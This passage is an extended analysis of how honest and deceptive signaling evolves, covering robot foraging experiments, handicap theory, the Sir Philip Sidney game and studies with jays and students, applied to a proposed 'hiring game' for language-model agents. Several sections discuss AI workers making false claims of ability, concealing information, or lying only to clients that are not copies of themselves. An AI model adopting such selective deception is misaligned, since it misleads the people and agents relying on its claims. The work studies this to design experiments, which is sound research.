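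For kinship to matter, relatives also need to compete with the rest of the population. *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009) cites theoretical work showing that competition among relatives who live close together can cancel the advantage of helping one another. An experimenter who let clones compete only with each other for places in the next generation could therefore see little effect of kinship.

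### Shared payoffs

A shared payoff can act like kinship between unrelated agents. If the worker receives a share s of whatever the client gains or loses, a weak worker's lie earns it 1 − c_W − s·d, so s replaces r in the condition for lying. With c_W = 0 and d = 3, a 40% share changes the lie's payoff from 1 to −0.2. The worker must share the client's losses for this to work, because a commission on gains alone would leave the payoff at 1.

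Selecting whole teams has a similar effect. In this scheme, an experimenter copies every member of the teams with the highest combined payoffs. A free lie to a teammate changes the team's total by 1 − d, which is a loss when d is above 1. But a lie to a client on another team still gains the liar's team 1, so team selection may produce agents that are honest only with their teammates.

### Robots that evolved to signal

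These predictions are hard to test in social animals, which tend to breed slowly and do poorly in laboratories. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, used simulated robots instead. They later loaded evolved controllers into physical robots, which behaved as the simulated ones had.

Ten robots at a time foraged in a square arena three meters wide. A food source and a poison source were near opposite corners. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. It gained a point for every twentieth of a second at the food and lost a point for every twentieth of a second at the poison. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light did not lower a robot's score, but attracting others to the food could, since only eight of the ten could feed at once and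 they sometimes pushed one another away.

Floreano and colleagues varied relatedness and the level of selection independently. A colony consisted of either ten clones (r = 1) or ten robots grouped at random (r = 0). The next generation came from either the best 20% of individual robots or all the robots in the best 20% of colonies. Each of the four combinations had 20 separate lines of 100 colonies, which evolved for 500 generations from random controllers. Control lines evolved with the robots' blue lights disabled.

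In three combinations, robots with working lights found food more efficiently than the controls, by 7.1% to 16.7% according to Mitri. Among clones selected by colony, 12 of the 20 lines evolved to light up near the food and approach blue light. In the other eight, robots lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Both are signaling systems of the kind Lewis described, but robots that signaled food scored 260 points on average, while those that signaled poison scored 197. Selection can therefore keep signals honest without producing the best available code. No line switched from one to the other during the last 200 generations, because a change in signals or responses alone would have broken the system.

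Only the unrelated robots selected as individuals evolved what Floreano and colleagues called deceptive signaling. In all 20 lines, they tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 lines robots still tended to approach blue light. They performed 4.7% worse than controls without lights. Kinship or colony-level selection alone was enough to prevent deceptive signaling, as expected if each gives a sender a stake in what happens to the receiver.

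### Why the robots never hid the food completely

Robots kept approaching lights even though the lights usually shone away from the food. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, traced this habit to an accidental cue. They first made robots flash blue light at random. As the robots got better at finding food, they gathered around it, so the light was concentrated there and revealed the food's location, although no robot was using it to inform others. Robots evolved to approach the light within about ten generations.

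They then let the use of the light evolve in 20 lines of unrelated, individually selected robots. At first the light again became a better guide to food, peaking at generation 16. But a robot that lit up while feeding attracted competitors, so selection favored keeping the light off near food. Over the next 30 generations, the light lost much of its information about where food was, and after generation 52 robots consistently lit up less often near the food than near the poison.

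But the information never disappeared entirely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection. Lighting up at the food harms a robot only if others come. While the light was a good guide to food, it strongly attracted other robots, so a robot that lit up there soon drew others. As more robots stayed dark near the food, the light became a poorer guide, others responded to it less, and lighting up did less harm. Eventually the benefit of staying dark was so small that mutation restored the light about as fast as selection removed it.

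Their evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not conclusive. Selection against lighting up near food was stronger when robots responded more to light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 lines. In another experiment, they cut mutation and recombination rates to a hundredth of their previous values from generation 250 onward. Robots then lit up near food 8% of the time instead of 12%, as expected if the explanation is right. But the light remained just as informative, because these robots also foraged better and more of them gathered at the food.

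Something similar could happen in the hiring game. As clients stop responding to free claims, weak workers gain less and less by lying, so selection for lying fades. Some weak workers might stay silent indefinitely because honesty no longer puts them at a disadvantage.

Calling these robots "deceptive" may be too strong. In her thesis, Mitri concluded that they had evolved to conceal information, not to deceive one another. Blue light still weakly indicated where the food was, so a slight attraction to it made sense. She attributed the fall in performance to the 2.3% of robots that were very strongly attracted to or repelled by light. These robots averaged 0.01 points per time step, compared with 0.29 for the best responders. But even if all the other robots had averaged 0.29, these few would have lowered the overall average by only about 2%, less than half of the 4.7% fall. Some of the remaining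 fall may have come from robots that followed lights away from food, and those lights would count as deceptive signals.

### Five levels of relatedness

In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested intermediate levels of relatedness as well as the two extremes. Groups now had eight robots, with room for six at the food, and selection always acted on individuals. The researchers set relatedness (r), the probability that a receiver is the sender's clone, by varying the number of clones in a group. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, for example, 42 of the 56 possible sender-receiver pairs are clones, so r = 0.75. They evolved 30 populations at each of five levels (0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 and 1), again for 500 generations.

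They measured reliability from the receiver's side, by recording where each robot saw the most blue light and how well this predicted the direction of the food. Reliability and performance both rose with relatedness, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.64. In control populations that could not see blue light, performance did not correlate significantly with relatedness (0.12). Kinship therefore seems to have improved foraging through the signals.

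The controls also help to distinguish concealment from accident. In the controls, robots could not see blue light, so they had no reason to hide their own. The light was less reliable among unrelated robots that could see it, and this difference must have evolved because of the light's effect on receivers.

The hiring game predicts that lying stops abruptly at a threshold, whereas the robots' reliability rose gradually. These results are compatible because how much a robot lost by attracting others depended on how crowded the food already was, so no single threshold applied to every occasion. If d varied from job to job in the hiring game and workers knew its value, they would lie for free only when d was below 1/r. As r rose, fewer jobs would meet that condition, so the overall lie rate would fall gradually.

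The amount robots signaled was a poor measure of their honesty. Total blue light had no significant correlation with relatedness (0.1), because related robots lit up more near the food but less elsewhere. More signaling was correlated with better performance among clones (0.88) but worse performance among unrelated robots (−0.49). Biologists face the same difficulty when they judge honesty by how often animals signal. Mitri and colleagues mention that barn swallow chicks beg less intensely among siblings than in mixed broods, while ground squirrels are more likely to give alarm calls among relatives. Researchers have interpreted both the decrease and the increase as signs of honesty.

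In another set of populations, every robot lost 0.04 points for each time step its light was on. The penalty was the same whether the light was at the food or elsewhere, so it gave honest senders no advantage over dishonest ones. Reliability and performance still rose with relatedness much as before, but the total amount of light now rose with relatedness too (0.48). How often robots signal can therefore track honesty in one setting but not in another.

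### What simple controllers can and cannot show

A robot in the later experiments had 11 inputs connected directly to 3 outputs, with 33 evolved connection strengths. It could not plan or reason about what other robots believed, so honest signals and concealment don't require either ability. More capable agents should be subject to the same selection pressures if their payoffs and relatedness are similar. The robots are therefore reasonable evidence of the direction in which kinship and conflict push a population, but little evidence of how far or how fast a population of language-model agents would move.

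The robots' blue light revealed the food by accident, because feeding robots crowded together. This cue, which is easy to miss in a table of payoffs, shaped what evolved afterwards. The short answers in the arithmetic market were a similar accident. Selection could act on such cues once receivers responded to them.

But the robots could not treat some receivers differently from others, so their signals could depend only on the average relatedness in the group. A language-model worker might recognize a client that runs on a copy of its own prompt, then tell that client the truth and lie to everyone else. Average relatedness would then predict its behavior poorly, and an experimenter would have to record lies to relatives and lies to strangers separately.

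Language models also differ from the robots in that they start with habits from training, whereas the robots started with random controllers. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the sender's role in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and wrote to a receiver whose goal was to match it. The model's own stated goal was a response slightly higher than the number, by an amount called the bias. The models almost always reported the true number plus the bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. On a scale where 1 means complete disclosure, messages scored 0.82 even at a bias of 0.12, where the most informative equilibrium would score 0.18. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

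Some of the models could have used the equilibrium strategy. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the strategy had, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. But in this experiment, reporting intervals would have left the sender worse off than full disclosure did, because the receiver was a statistical program fitted to each model's messages and could subtract the exaggeration. If the receiver had taken the numbers at face value, the same exaggerated messages would have produced exactly the response that was best for the sender.

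These models had also not evolved in the game, so the result describes a population before selection. An experimenter who starts with such models may see informative messages for many generations only because selection has not had time to change the models.

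## The cost of a false signal

Between strangers in the hiring game, claims convey nothing if senders lose nothing by making them, because a weak worker gains as much from being hired as a strong one does. Claims could still be honest if making them reduced the sender's payoff. Biologists have argued for fifty years about whether honest senders must bear this loss. Zahavi said they must, but in most later models it is enough that a liar would bear it.

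### Zahavi's argument

In *Mate Selection* and later writings, Zahavi argued roughly as follows.

1. A signal has to be reliable to have any effect, since receivers come to ignore one that predicts nothing.
2. If a signal costs its sender nothing extra, low-quality senders will give it too, and it will stop being reliable.
3. Only a high-quality sender can afford a signal that lowers its chances of survival. A peacock that stays alive in spite of his train has shown that he is strong.
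4. Reliable signals therefore have to be costly, and selection favors them because they are costly.

The second step is the weakest. It assumes that a signal has the same cost for every sender, but a signal could do no harm to a strong sender and severe harm to a weak one. The third step has a related gap, because a loss of survival separates strong senders from weak ones only if the weak lose more from it or gain less from the response. Penn and Számadó point out that Zahavi did suggest a mechanism in 1977, proposing that males adjust their displays to what their condition allows them to bear. They consider this a sound but separate hypothesis.

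Their main objection is to the fourth step. Zahavi held that waste itself makes a signal convincing, and he proposed a special process, "signal selection", that favors waste while the rest of natural selection favors efficiency. He also thought the principle applied to every signal. But a peacock that could attract as many females with a smaller train would live longer and leave more descendants, so ordinary selection should remove any part of the train that only uses up resources.

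### What Grafen's model assumes

In Grafen's 1990 model, males differ in quality and females cannot see the difference. Each male develops a signal whose strength can depend on his quality. Females respond more favorably to stronger signals, but a stronger signal also lowers the male's chance of survival. The crucial assumption is that the same increase in signal strength lowers survival more for a low-quality male than for a high-quality one.

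In this model, a male's fitness is his chance of survival multiplied by his mating success, because he has to be alive to mate. Suppose an ornament raises mating success by 60% but cuts survival by 30% for a high-quality male and by 50% for a low-quality one. The ornament multiplies the high-quality male's fitness by 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12, a gain of 12%. It multiplies the low-quality male's fitness by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, a loss of 20%. Only high-quality males should therefore grow the ornament, which makes it a reliable signal of quality.

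The high-quality male dies sooner on average, but he leaves more descendants than he would without the ornament. Whether the ornament is a handicap depends on the definition. Penn and Számadó found the word used for any trait that lowers survival, for a trait that is costlier than necessary, and for a trait that is honest because it is costly. Grafen's males have handicaps only in the first sense.

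Grafen nevertheless concluded that any character that signals quality must be a handicap. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) trace this conclusion to two further assumptions, that a stronger signal always costs more and that the lowest-quality males give no signal and bear no cost. Under these assumptions, every male above the lowest quality must bear some cost, so the model could not have produced a cost-free honest signal. Számadó and colleagues grant that the assumptions may be realistic for some animals, but the cost to honest senders comes from those assumptions and is not a requirement of honesty.

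### The price of a claim in the hiring game

Suppose that clients hire every worker who claims to be strong and decline the rest. A strong worker gets 1 − c_S by claiming and 0 by staying silent, so it does at least as well by claiming if c_S is at most 1. A weak worker gets 1 − c_W by claiming and 0 by staying silent, so it has no reason to lie if c_W is at least 1. Clients then earn b from each worker who claims and avoid losing d on each who is silent, and no other hiring rule would earn them more. The honest equilibrium is therefore stable when

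c_S ≤ 1 ≤ c_W.

If one of the costs is exactly 1, the worker does equally well either way and a different rule could spread by chance, so an experimenter should keep both costs some distance from 1.

| c_S | c_W | Strong worker's payoff from claiming | Weak worker's payoff from claiming | What workers do while clients hire claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | Only the strong claim |
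| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | −0.2 | Only the strong claim |
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | Only the strong claim |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | All claim |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | All claim |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | No one claims |

In the first three rows, the cost to honest workers ranges from nearly the whole value of the job to less than nothing, and honesty survives throughout. A negative c_S means that a strong worker profits from the claim itself, as it would if it made the claim by publishing a piece of work it could reuse. In the fourth row, honest workers give up 90% of what the job is worth and lying still pays. (When c_W is positive but below 1, honest and false claims can sometimes coexist.)

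Because the job is worth the same to both kinds of worker, only a *differential cost*, one that is higher for a false claim than for a true one, can reliably separate them. A flat fee for every claim would not separate them. An experimenter with language-model agents could require every claim to include the answer to a long multiplication and charge workers for each token they write. Strong workers, who have a calculator, would pay almost nothing. Weak workers would have to write out the whole calculation, and if that cost more than the job was worth, they would do better to stay silent. Penalties that clients or other workers impose on liars could also raise c_W.

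This arrangement should also eliminate any waste that can be removed without helping liars. If strong workers found a shorter way to give the answer, and workers without a calculator couldn't use it, c_S would fall, the shorter claim would spread, and claims would stay honest. If weak workers could use the shortcut too, they would begin to benefit from lying. *Why does costly signalling evolve?* (Számadó and Penn, 2015) states the general point that honest signals stay costly only if some constraint ties their cost to the cost a liar would face. Deer antlers might be an example if even the strongest deer couldn't grow a large pair without using up minerals.

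Between relatives a smaller price is enough, since c_W only has to reach 1 − r·d.

### The Sir Philip Sidney game

A signal that costs liars and honest senders the same can still keep senders honest if liars gain less from the response they want. The standard example is the Sir Philip Sidney game, which John Maynard Smith published in 1991.

A donor has water that it can give or keep but not divide. The beneficiary is either needy or healthy, and only the beneficiary knows which. Their chances of survival are as follows.

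| | If the donor gives | If the donor keeps the water |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | U | 1 |
| Needy beneficiary | 1 | 0 |
| Healthy beneficiary | 1 | V |

The beneficiary can signal that it is needy. Signaling has a cost c, so a beneficiary that signals and gets the water survives with probability 1 − c. The donor and beneficiary are relatives with relatedness r, so selection acts on each one's own survival plus r times the other's.

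Suppose that the donor gives only when it receives a signal. A healthy beneficiary that stays silent gets V + r, since the donor keeps the water and survives for certain. If it signals falsely, it gets 1 − c + rU. Honesty is at least as good as lying when V + r ≥ 1 − c + rU, or

c ≥ (1 − V) − r(1 − U).

The first term is the benefit of the water to a healthy beneficiary. The second is how much the beneficiary loses from the donor's sacrifice because the two are related. The signal's cost must be at least the first term minus the second.

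With U = 0.8, V = 0.7 and r = 0.5, the minimum cost is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. At that cost, a healthy beneficiary gets 1.2 whether or not it lies. At a cost of 0.1, it would get 1.3 by lying. If V rises to 0.9, water is worth 0.1 to a healthy beneficiary, the same amount it loses through the donor's sacrifice, so the minimum cost falls to 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. Free signals can then be honest, as free claims can be in the hiring game when a weak worker shares enough of the client's loss.

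A needy beneficiary must also be willing to signal. It gets 1 − c + rU if it signals and r if it doesn't, so it signals as long as c is at most 1 − r(1 − U), which is 0.9 in both examples. Water is worth 1 to a needy beneficiary but only 1 − V to a healthy one, a difference biologists call a *differential benefit*. The same fee can therefore deter healthy beneficiaries without deterring needy ones.

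The donor has two conditions of its own. It must prefer to give when it receives a signal, which requires r(1 − c) ≥ 1 − U. It must also prefer to keep the water when it receives none, which requires r(1 − V) ≤ 1 − U. Together:

r(1 − V) ≤ 1 − U ≤ r(1 − c).

The donor must lose more by giving than the benefit of helping a healthy relative, but less than the benefit of helping a needy one. In the example with V = 0.7 and c = 0.2, the donor loses 0.2, and the benefits are 0.15 for a healthy relative and 0.4 for a needy one, so the condition holds. It also holds with V = 0.9 and c = 0, where the loss is still 0.2 and the benefits are 0.05 and 0.5. Outside this range, the donor should do the same thing whatever it hears, so a signal has no use.

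An honest equilibrium can be stable even if it leaves the players worse off than having no signals. The next table compares the two cases for U = 0.8, V = 0.7, r = 0.5 and c = 0.2. Each figure is one side's average survival plus half of the other side's.

| Share of beneficiaries that are needy | Arrangement | Beneficiary | Donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Honest signals | 1.20 | 1.275 |
| 50% | No signals, donor always gives | 1.40 | 1.30 |
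| 10% | Honest signals | 1.20 | 1.335 |
| 10% | No signals, donor always keeps the water | 1.13 | 1.315 |

When half of the beneficiaries are needy, both the donor and the beneficiaries do better without signals. The donor would gain 0.025 from the information if signals were harmless, but it loses 0.05 because signaling harms its relatives. When only a tenth are needy, both sides gain from honest signaling. The conditions for honesty are the same in both cases because each one compares a sender's or receiver's options in a known state. They determine whether honest signaling can last once established, but not whether a population will start using it.

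### Costs or trade-offs

In the Sidney game, the needy beneficiary bears a cost of 0.2 for telling the truth only because Maynard Smith gave true and false signals the same cost. If only healthy beneficiaries bore the cost, needy ones could signal for free and signals would stay honest. The needy beneficiary's cost therefore supports Zahavi less than it seems to.

The 2023 paper by Számadó and colleagues generalizes this point to signals of any strength. Suppose that a sender of quality q asks for an amount z of some resource, and that the receiver would do best to give z*. Let B(z) be the benefit of getting z. Signaling also changes the sender's fitness directly, by an amount T that they call the *trade-off function*. When the two effects add up, honesty is stable if T has the form

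T = D(q) − B′(z*)·(z − z*) − (½B″(z*) + ε)·(z − z*)² + …, with ε > 0.

The first term, D(q), is what an honest sender of quality q gains or loses by signaling at equilibrium. It can be negative, zero or positive without affecting stability. The second term cancels the slope of the benefit at z*, so a sender gains nothing by asking for slightly more. The third makes fitness fall on both sides of z*, so z* is the sender's best request.

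Suppose each unit of food adds 1 to a well-fed chick's fitness, so the chick always wants more, but its parent does best to give it one unit. With ε = 1, T is D − (z − 1) − (z − 1)². If the chick asks for one unit, its fitness is 1 + D. If it asks for two, it gains 2 from the food, but T falls to D − 2, so its fitness is D. Lying therefore lowers its fitness by 1, whatever D is. If the parent fed the chick extra for being its offspring, or a parasite weakened the chick, D would change but the chick would be just as honest.

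D is the same for every request the chick could make, so it can't affect which request is best. When components of fitness multiply, as in Grafen's model, D also appears in the other terms, but there are still stable equilibria at which honest signaling leaves fitness unchanged or even increases it. Számadó and colleagues infer that measuring how much fitness honest animals lose by signaling can't reveal why they are honest.

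Their method works backward from honesty to the trade-offs that would support it, so it doesn't show that real animals face such trade-offs. As they acknowledge, it also doesn't show that evolution will find the honest equilibrium when others exist. Their evidence against costly signals in nature is less decisive than the mathematics. They cite findings that the peacock's train does not hinder movement and that males with longer trains take off faster. But if stronger males grow longer trains, they could take off faster despite the extra load. A better test would compare the same male with a longer and a shorter train.

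In their later synthesis, Számadó and colleagues extend the theory to dishonesty. If senders of different quality face the same trade-off, nothing keeps the low-quality ones from giving the same signal as the high-quality ones. *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, applies this to animals that display more when they are close to death. They have little future left to protect, so they lose little by exaggerating. An AI agent could be in the same position. In a market that removes bankrupt agents, a fee for false claims can't deter an agent that is about to go bankrupt anyway, because it will be removed with or without the fee.

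### Signals that no one can fake

Some signals are honest because a low-quality sender cannot give them at all. Biologists call such a signal an *index*. For example, a tiger that scratches a tree as high as it can reach leaves a mark higher than a smaller tiger can reach. In the hiring game, a claim would be an index if it had to include a file that only the strong workers' tool could produce, because weak workers would be unable to make that claim.

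Jay Biernaskie, Alan Grafen and Jennifer Perry argued in 2014 that the cost of dishonesty can explain indices, which Számadó and Penn treat as an alternative to costly signaling. The physical link between quality and signal must itself have evolved. Suppose an ornament's growth can depend closely or loosely on an animal's condition. If an oversized ornament harms a weak animal more than it helps, then animals whose ornaments track their condition closely do better, because they never overinvest. Selection tightens the link until weak animals can no longer grow large ornaments. The signal is then impossible for them to fake because faking put earlier weak animals at a disadvantage.

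The same could happen to workers' prompts. While c_W is above 1, a worker whose code automatically checks for the tool before making a claim would do better than one that decides afresh each time and sometimes makes a false claim by mistake, so the check could become universal. If the experimenter later lowered c_W, lying would be advantageous again, but the workers might stay honest until a mutation removed the check. An honest population is therefore weak evidence that c_W is currently high.

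In *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (2018), Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen start from a trait that already increases with quality for reasons unrelated to communication. For example, if healthier birds already grow longer tails, females can use tail length as a cue, and males then gain by exaggerating it. In the model, the resulting signals range from ones hardly more costly than the original cue to extravagant, costly ones. How costly an honest signal is therefore depends on the circumstances, whereas Zahavi claimed that honest signals must always be costly.

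The critics accept that physical constraints can keep signals honest and that signals range from free to costly. They object to calling costly signaling the ultimate explanation, since the continuum also includes signals that benefit the sender directly. The two sides agree on most of the biology, including that a low-quality sender stays honest because it would lose by lying. Some of the remaining dispute is about words. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (Fromhage, 2022) traces this to Zahavi's use of "handicap" for several distinct ideas, some of them incompatible with Darwinian logic. The difference that matters for designing an experiment is that Zahavi's original principle predicts that honesty will collapse if c_S falls to zero while c_W stays high, and the later models predict that it won't.

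### An experiment with blue jays

*An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* points out that the Sidney game and similar models show only that costs could keep signals honest, not that they do. Field evidence is hard to get because no weak animal gives the strong signal at an honest equilibrium, so researchers can't observe what the cost to it would have been. An experimenter usually has to create the opportunity for a false signal. According to Webster (2018), very few studies have tested whether producing a signal is harder on low-quality animals than on high-quality ones.

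Polnaszek and Stephens (2014), in *Why not lie?*, studied signaling with pairs of blue jays in adjacent cages. A red light visible only to the sender showed which of two states held. The sender then signaled by hopping onto one of two perches, and the receiver responded by choosing a perch on the same side or the opposite one. The receiver earned food if its choice matched the state. In one treatment, the sender earned food for the same choices. In the other, the sender earned food if the receiver responded as though one particular state held, regardless of the actual state. They set the cost of the signal by making the sender fly back and forth between perches before signaling.

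When the birds' interests matched, senders were honest at every cost level. When their interests conflicted, senders often deceived receivers if signals cost little, but deception fell sharply as the cost rose. Receivers followed signals more often when the signals were reliable. Polnaszek and Stephens concluded that costs had kept the signals honest and took this as support for the handicap principle.

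Számadó and Penn praised the experiment but disputed the conclusion. The receivers couldn't see the extra flights, so the senders weren't proving anything by wasting energy. The experiment also didn't test Grafen's model. The light didn't make a bird stronger or weaker, and the flights were equally long in both states, so there was no differential cost. The reward differed instead, which makes this a case of differential benefit, as in the Sidney game. If a true signal earns the sender 1, a successful lie earns it a − b (where a is the sender's payoff when the receiver responds as the sender wants and b its payoff otherwise), and either signal costs c, then honesty requires a − b < c < 1. Honest birds bore a cost only because the experimenters imposed it on true signals too, and imposing it on false signals alone should have worked just as well.

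These criticisms seem right about the handicap principle, but they don't change the main result, which is that putting a cost on signals reduced lying, and only where the birds had a reason to lie. Számadó and Penn also object that the birds learned within their lifetimes and that the experimenters imposed the costs, so the study can't show that such costs would evolve. This objection matters much less for an experiment with AI agents, in which someone does set the costs, than for a theory of birdsong. *Why are signals reliable?* (Polnaszek and Stephens, 2015) took a more moderate position, concluding that costs are necessary for honesty in some circumstances but not all.

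### An experiment with students

The evidence from jays could not show what happens when honest signals cost nothing and false ones cost a lot. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) varied the two costs separately in an experiment with 196 students in Budapest. A computer assigned each signaller high or low quality. The signaller chose one of two signals, and a receiver who saw only the signal decided whether to hand over a resource. Signallers earned 1,200 forints if they got the resource. Receivers succeeded if they gave it to high-quality signallers and withheld it from low-quality ones. This game is almost the same as the hiring game, where the stronger signal corresponds to making the claim and the weaker one to staying silent.

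The nine treatments combined three cost structures with three payments. Dividing the extra cost of the stronger signal by the 1,200-forint reward puts that cost in the hiring game's terms.

| Cost structure | c_S | c_W | Prediction of later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals cost the same | 0 | 0 | Not honest |
| Stronger signal costs everyone 1,500 more | 1.25 | 1.25 | Not honest |
| Stronger signal costs low-quality players 1,500 more and high-quality players 200 more | 0.17 | 1.25 | Honest |

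Within each cost structure, a high-quality player who gave the stronger signal received 100 forints, paid 100 or did neither. If signals are honest only when honest senders pay, they should have been honest in the three treatments where these players paid and dishonest in the other six. The later models predict honesty in all three treatments with the last cost structure, regardless of whether high-quality players paid or received money.

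The cost structure affected reliability much more than the payment did. Honesty was very high even when high-quality players received money for giving the stronger signal, as long as that signal was expensive for low-quality players. This is strong evidence against the claim that honest senders must pay to signal.

The comparison of sizes is less informative because the payments changed in steps of only 100 forints, while the cost structures differed by up to 1,500. The stronger signal was also never cheaper than the weaker one for high-quality players. In the treatment that paid them 100 forints for the stronger signal, they would have received 300 for the weaker one, so they still gave up 200 to make an honest claim. In the terms of the 2023 model, the experimenters varied D and held c_S at 0.17, so they did not test the hiring game's prediction that claims would remain honest with c_S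 at zero or below.

### Learners that did without signals

In *Maynard Smith revisited* (2025), Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi had reinforcement-learning agents play the Sidney game. Each agent kept a table of estimated rewards for each act and updated it after every round. Beneficiaries could stay silent, give a weak signal at a cost of 0.25 or give a strong one at a cost of 0.75. Donors could give or keep the resource. Rewards included the relative's survival, weighted by r. The experiment used 1,000 pairs of agents at each of three settings. Each pair played 500 rounds, the first 50 of which were random exploration.

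| r | V | U | Donor's loss from giving (1 − U) | Benefit of giving to a healthy relative, r(1 − V) | Benefit of giving to a needy relative that doesn't signal, r | Beneficiaries that learned never to signal | What donors most often learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 83.3% | Always keep (97.1%) |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.8 | 46.1% | Always give (94.6%) |
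| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.9 | 82.4% | Always give (48.2%) |

Silence was the most common result at every setting. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi concluded that the Sidney game provides no incentive for honest signaling, and that donors often do best by giving without being asked.

But none of the three settings allows an honest equilibrium, which requires the donor's loss to fall between the benefit of helping a healthy relative and the benefit of helping a needy one. In the first setting, the loss exceeds both benefits, so the donor should keep the resource even if it knows the relative is needy. In the other two, the loss is below both, so the donor should give even if it knows the relative is healthy. A signal could not have improved the donor's decision in any of the three.

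The beneficiary was also either always needy or always healthy in each run, which removed the uncertainty that signals exist to resolve. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi justified this by noting, correctly, that Maynard Smith's conditions don't depend on how often beneficiaries are needy, since each condition compares payoffs in a known state. But a donor whose partner is needy in all 500 rounds can learn from its own rewards whether to give, and a beneficiary whose state never changes can't learn to signal in one state and stay silent in the other. The agents as described also based their choices on what both players had done in the previous round, so it is unclear how a donor could have responded to the current signal.

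The study shows that learners can settle on giving without signals, as an earlier simulation with a genetic algorithm also found, but it can't show that they would do so where signals are useful. A fairer test would redraw the beneficiary's state every round, let the donor see the current signal before it acts, and use values at which honesty is possible. With U = 0.8, V = 0.7, r = 0.5, a signal cost slightly above 0.2 and one in ten beneficiaries needy, both sides would do better with honest signals than without any. If the learners still didn't signal, it would probably be because they had failed to discover signaling.

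## Stable mixtures of honesty and lying

Johnstone and Grafen (1993) argued in *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* that signals will almost never be perfectly honest. Receivers benefit from responding to a signal that is honest on average, so they can tolerate some lies. If senders use several signaling strategies at equilibrium, some of those can therefore be dishonest.

In the hiring game, this could happen if a few weak workers could lie at low cost. Suppose 30 of 100 workers are strong. A false claim costs most weak workers 1.2, but it costs 7 of the 70 only 0.2, perhaps because they can reuse a claim that a strong worker made. While clients hire all claimants, those 7 gain 0.8 each by lying, and the other 63 do better by staying silent. Clients receive 37 claims, of which 81% are true. They earn more by believing claims than by hiring no one as long as d is less than about 4.3 times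 b. In that case the lying persists, because clients can't tell which 7 claims are false and so keep hiring all claimants.

The liars in this example have an advantage that other weak workers lack. But lying can also persist when all weak workers face the same costs and payoffs. This happens in a *hybrid equilibrium*, where some senders lie and receivers believe the signal only some of the time.

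### The hybrid equilibrium of the hiring game

Suppose that a false claim costs less than the job is worth but is not free (c_W is between 0 and 1). Suppose also that c_S is below c_W and that clients would lose money by hiring blindly. If all workers were honest and clients hired every claimant, a weak worker would gain 1 − c_W by lying, so liars would spread. If all weak workers lied, clients would lose money by hiring claimants, so clients who hire no one would spread. Workers would then bear the cost of making claims without getting hired.

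A mixture can last only if the coexisting strategies on each side do equally well. Let h be the share of claimants that clients hire.

1. All the strong workers claim, and so does a share L of the weak ones. For each worker it meets, a client who hires every claimant gains xb on average from the strong and loses (1 − x)L·d on the weak.
2. A client who hires no one gets 0. Both kinds of client can persist only if xb = (1 − x)L·d, which gives

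   L = x·b / ((1 − x)·d).

3. A weak worker gets h − c_W on average by claiming and 0 by staying silent. Liars and honest workers can both persist only if h = c_W.
4. A strong worker gets c_W − c_S by claiming and 0 by staying silent, so strong workers always claim. Silent workers are therefore all weak, and clients have no reason to hire them.

With x = 0.3 and b = d = 1, the lie rate is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. Of 100 workers, 30 strong ones and 30 weak ones claim. If d rises to 3, the lie rate falls to 0.3/2.1 = 0.14, and only 10 weak workers claim. These averages are the same whether 43% of the workers have a rule to always claim or every worker has a rule to lie 43% of the time when weak.

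Clients break even at this equilibrium because lying spreads until they do no better by acting on claims than by hiring no one. Claims still carry information (0.28 bits when b = d and x = 0.3). Weak workers also break even. Only strong workers are better off than they would be without claims or hiring, by c_W − c_S each.

### How each payoff changes the mixture

The table shows the equilibrium for 100 workers, 30 of them strong, with b = 1. The last row is the honest equilibrium, which replaces the mixture once c_W is above 1.

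| d | c_W | Lie rate | Share of claimants that clients hire | Share of claims that are true | Strong workers who get jobs | Weak workers who get jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 20% | 50% | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 80% | 50% | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 20% | 75% | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 80% | 75% | 24 | 8 |
| 1 or 3 | 1.2 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 30 | 0 |

Raising the cost of lying from 0.2 to 0.8 makes clients four times as likely to hire a claimant at equilibrium, but it doesn't change the equilibrium lie rate. If the population starts at equilibrium, a false claim loses 0.6 on average right after the increase, so liars become rarer. Hiring claimants then becomes profitable, so trusting clients multiply. As trust rises, the average payoff from lying rises too, and liars recover. The population returns to equilibrium only when clients hire 80% of claimants and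 43% of weak workers lie, the same share as before. An experimenter who stopped before liars recovered would conclude that the higher cost had reduced lying.

The higher cost makes deception more successful. When d is 1, the number of weak workers who win jobs with a false claim rises from 6 to 24. The liars disappear only when c_W passes 1, and then completely.

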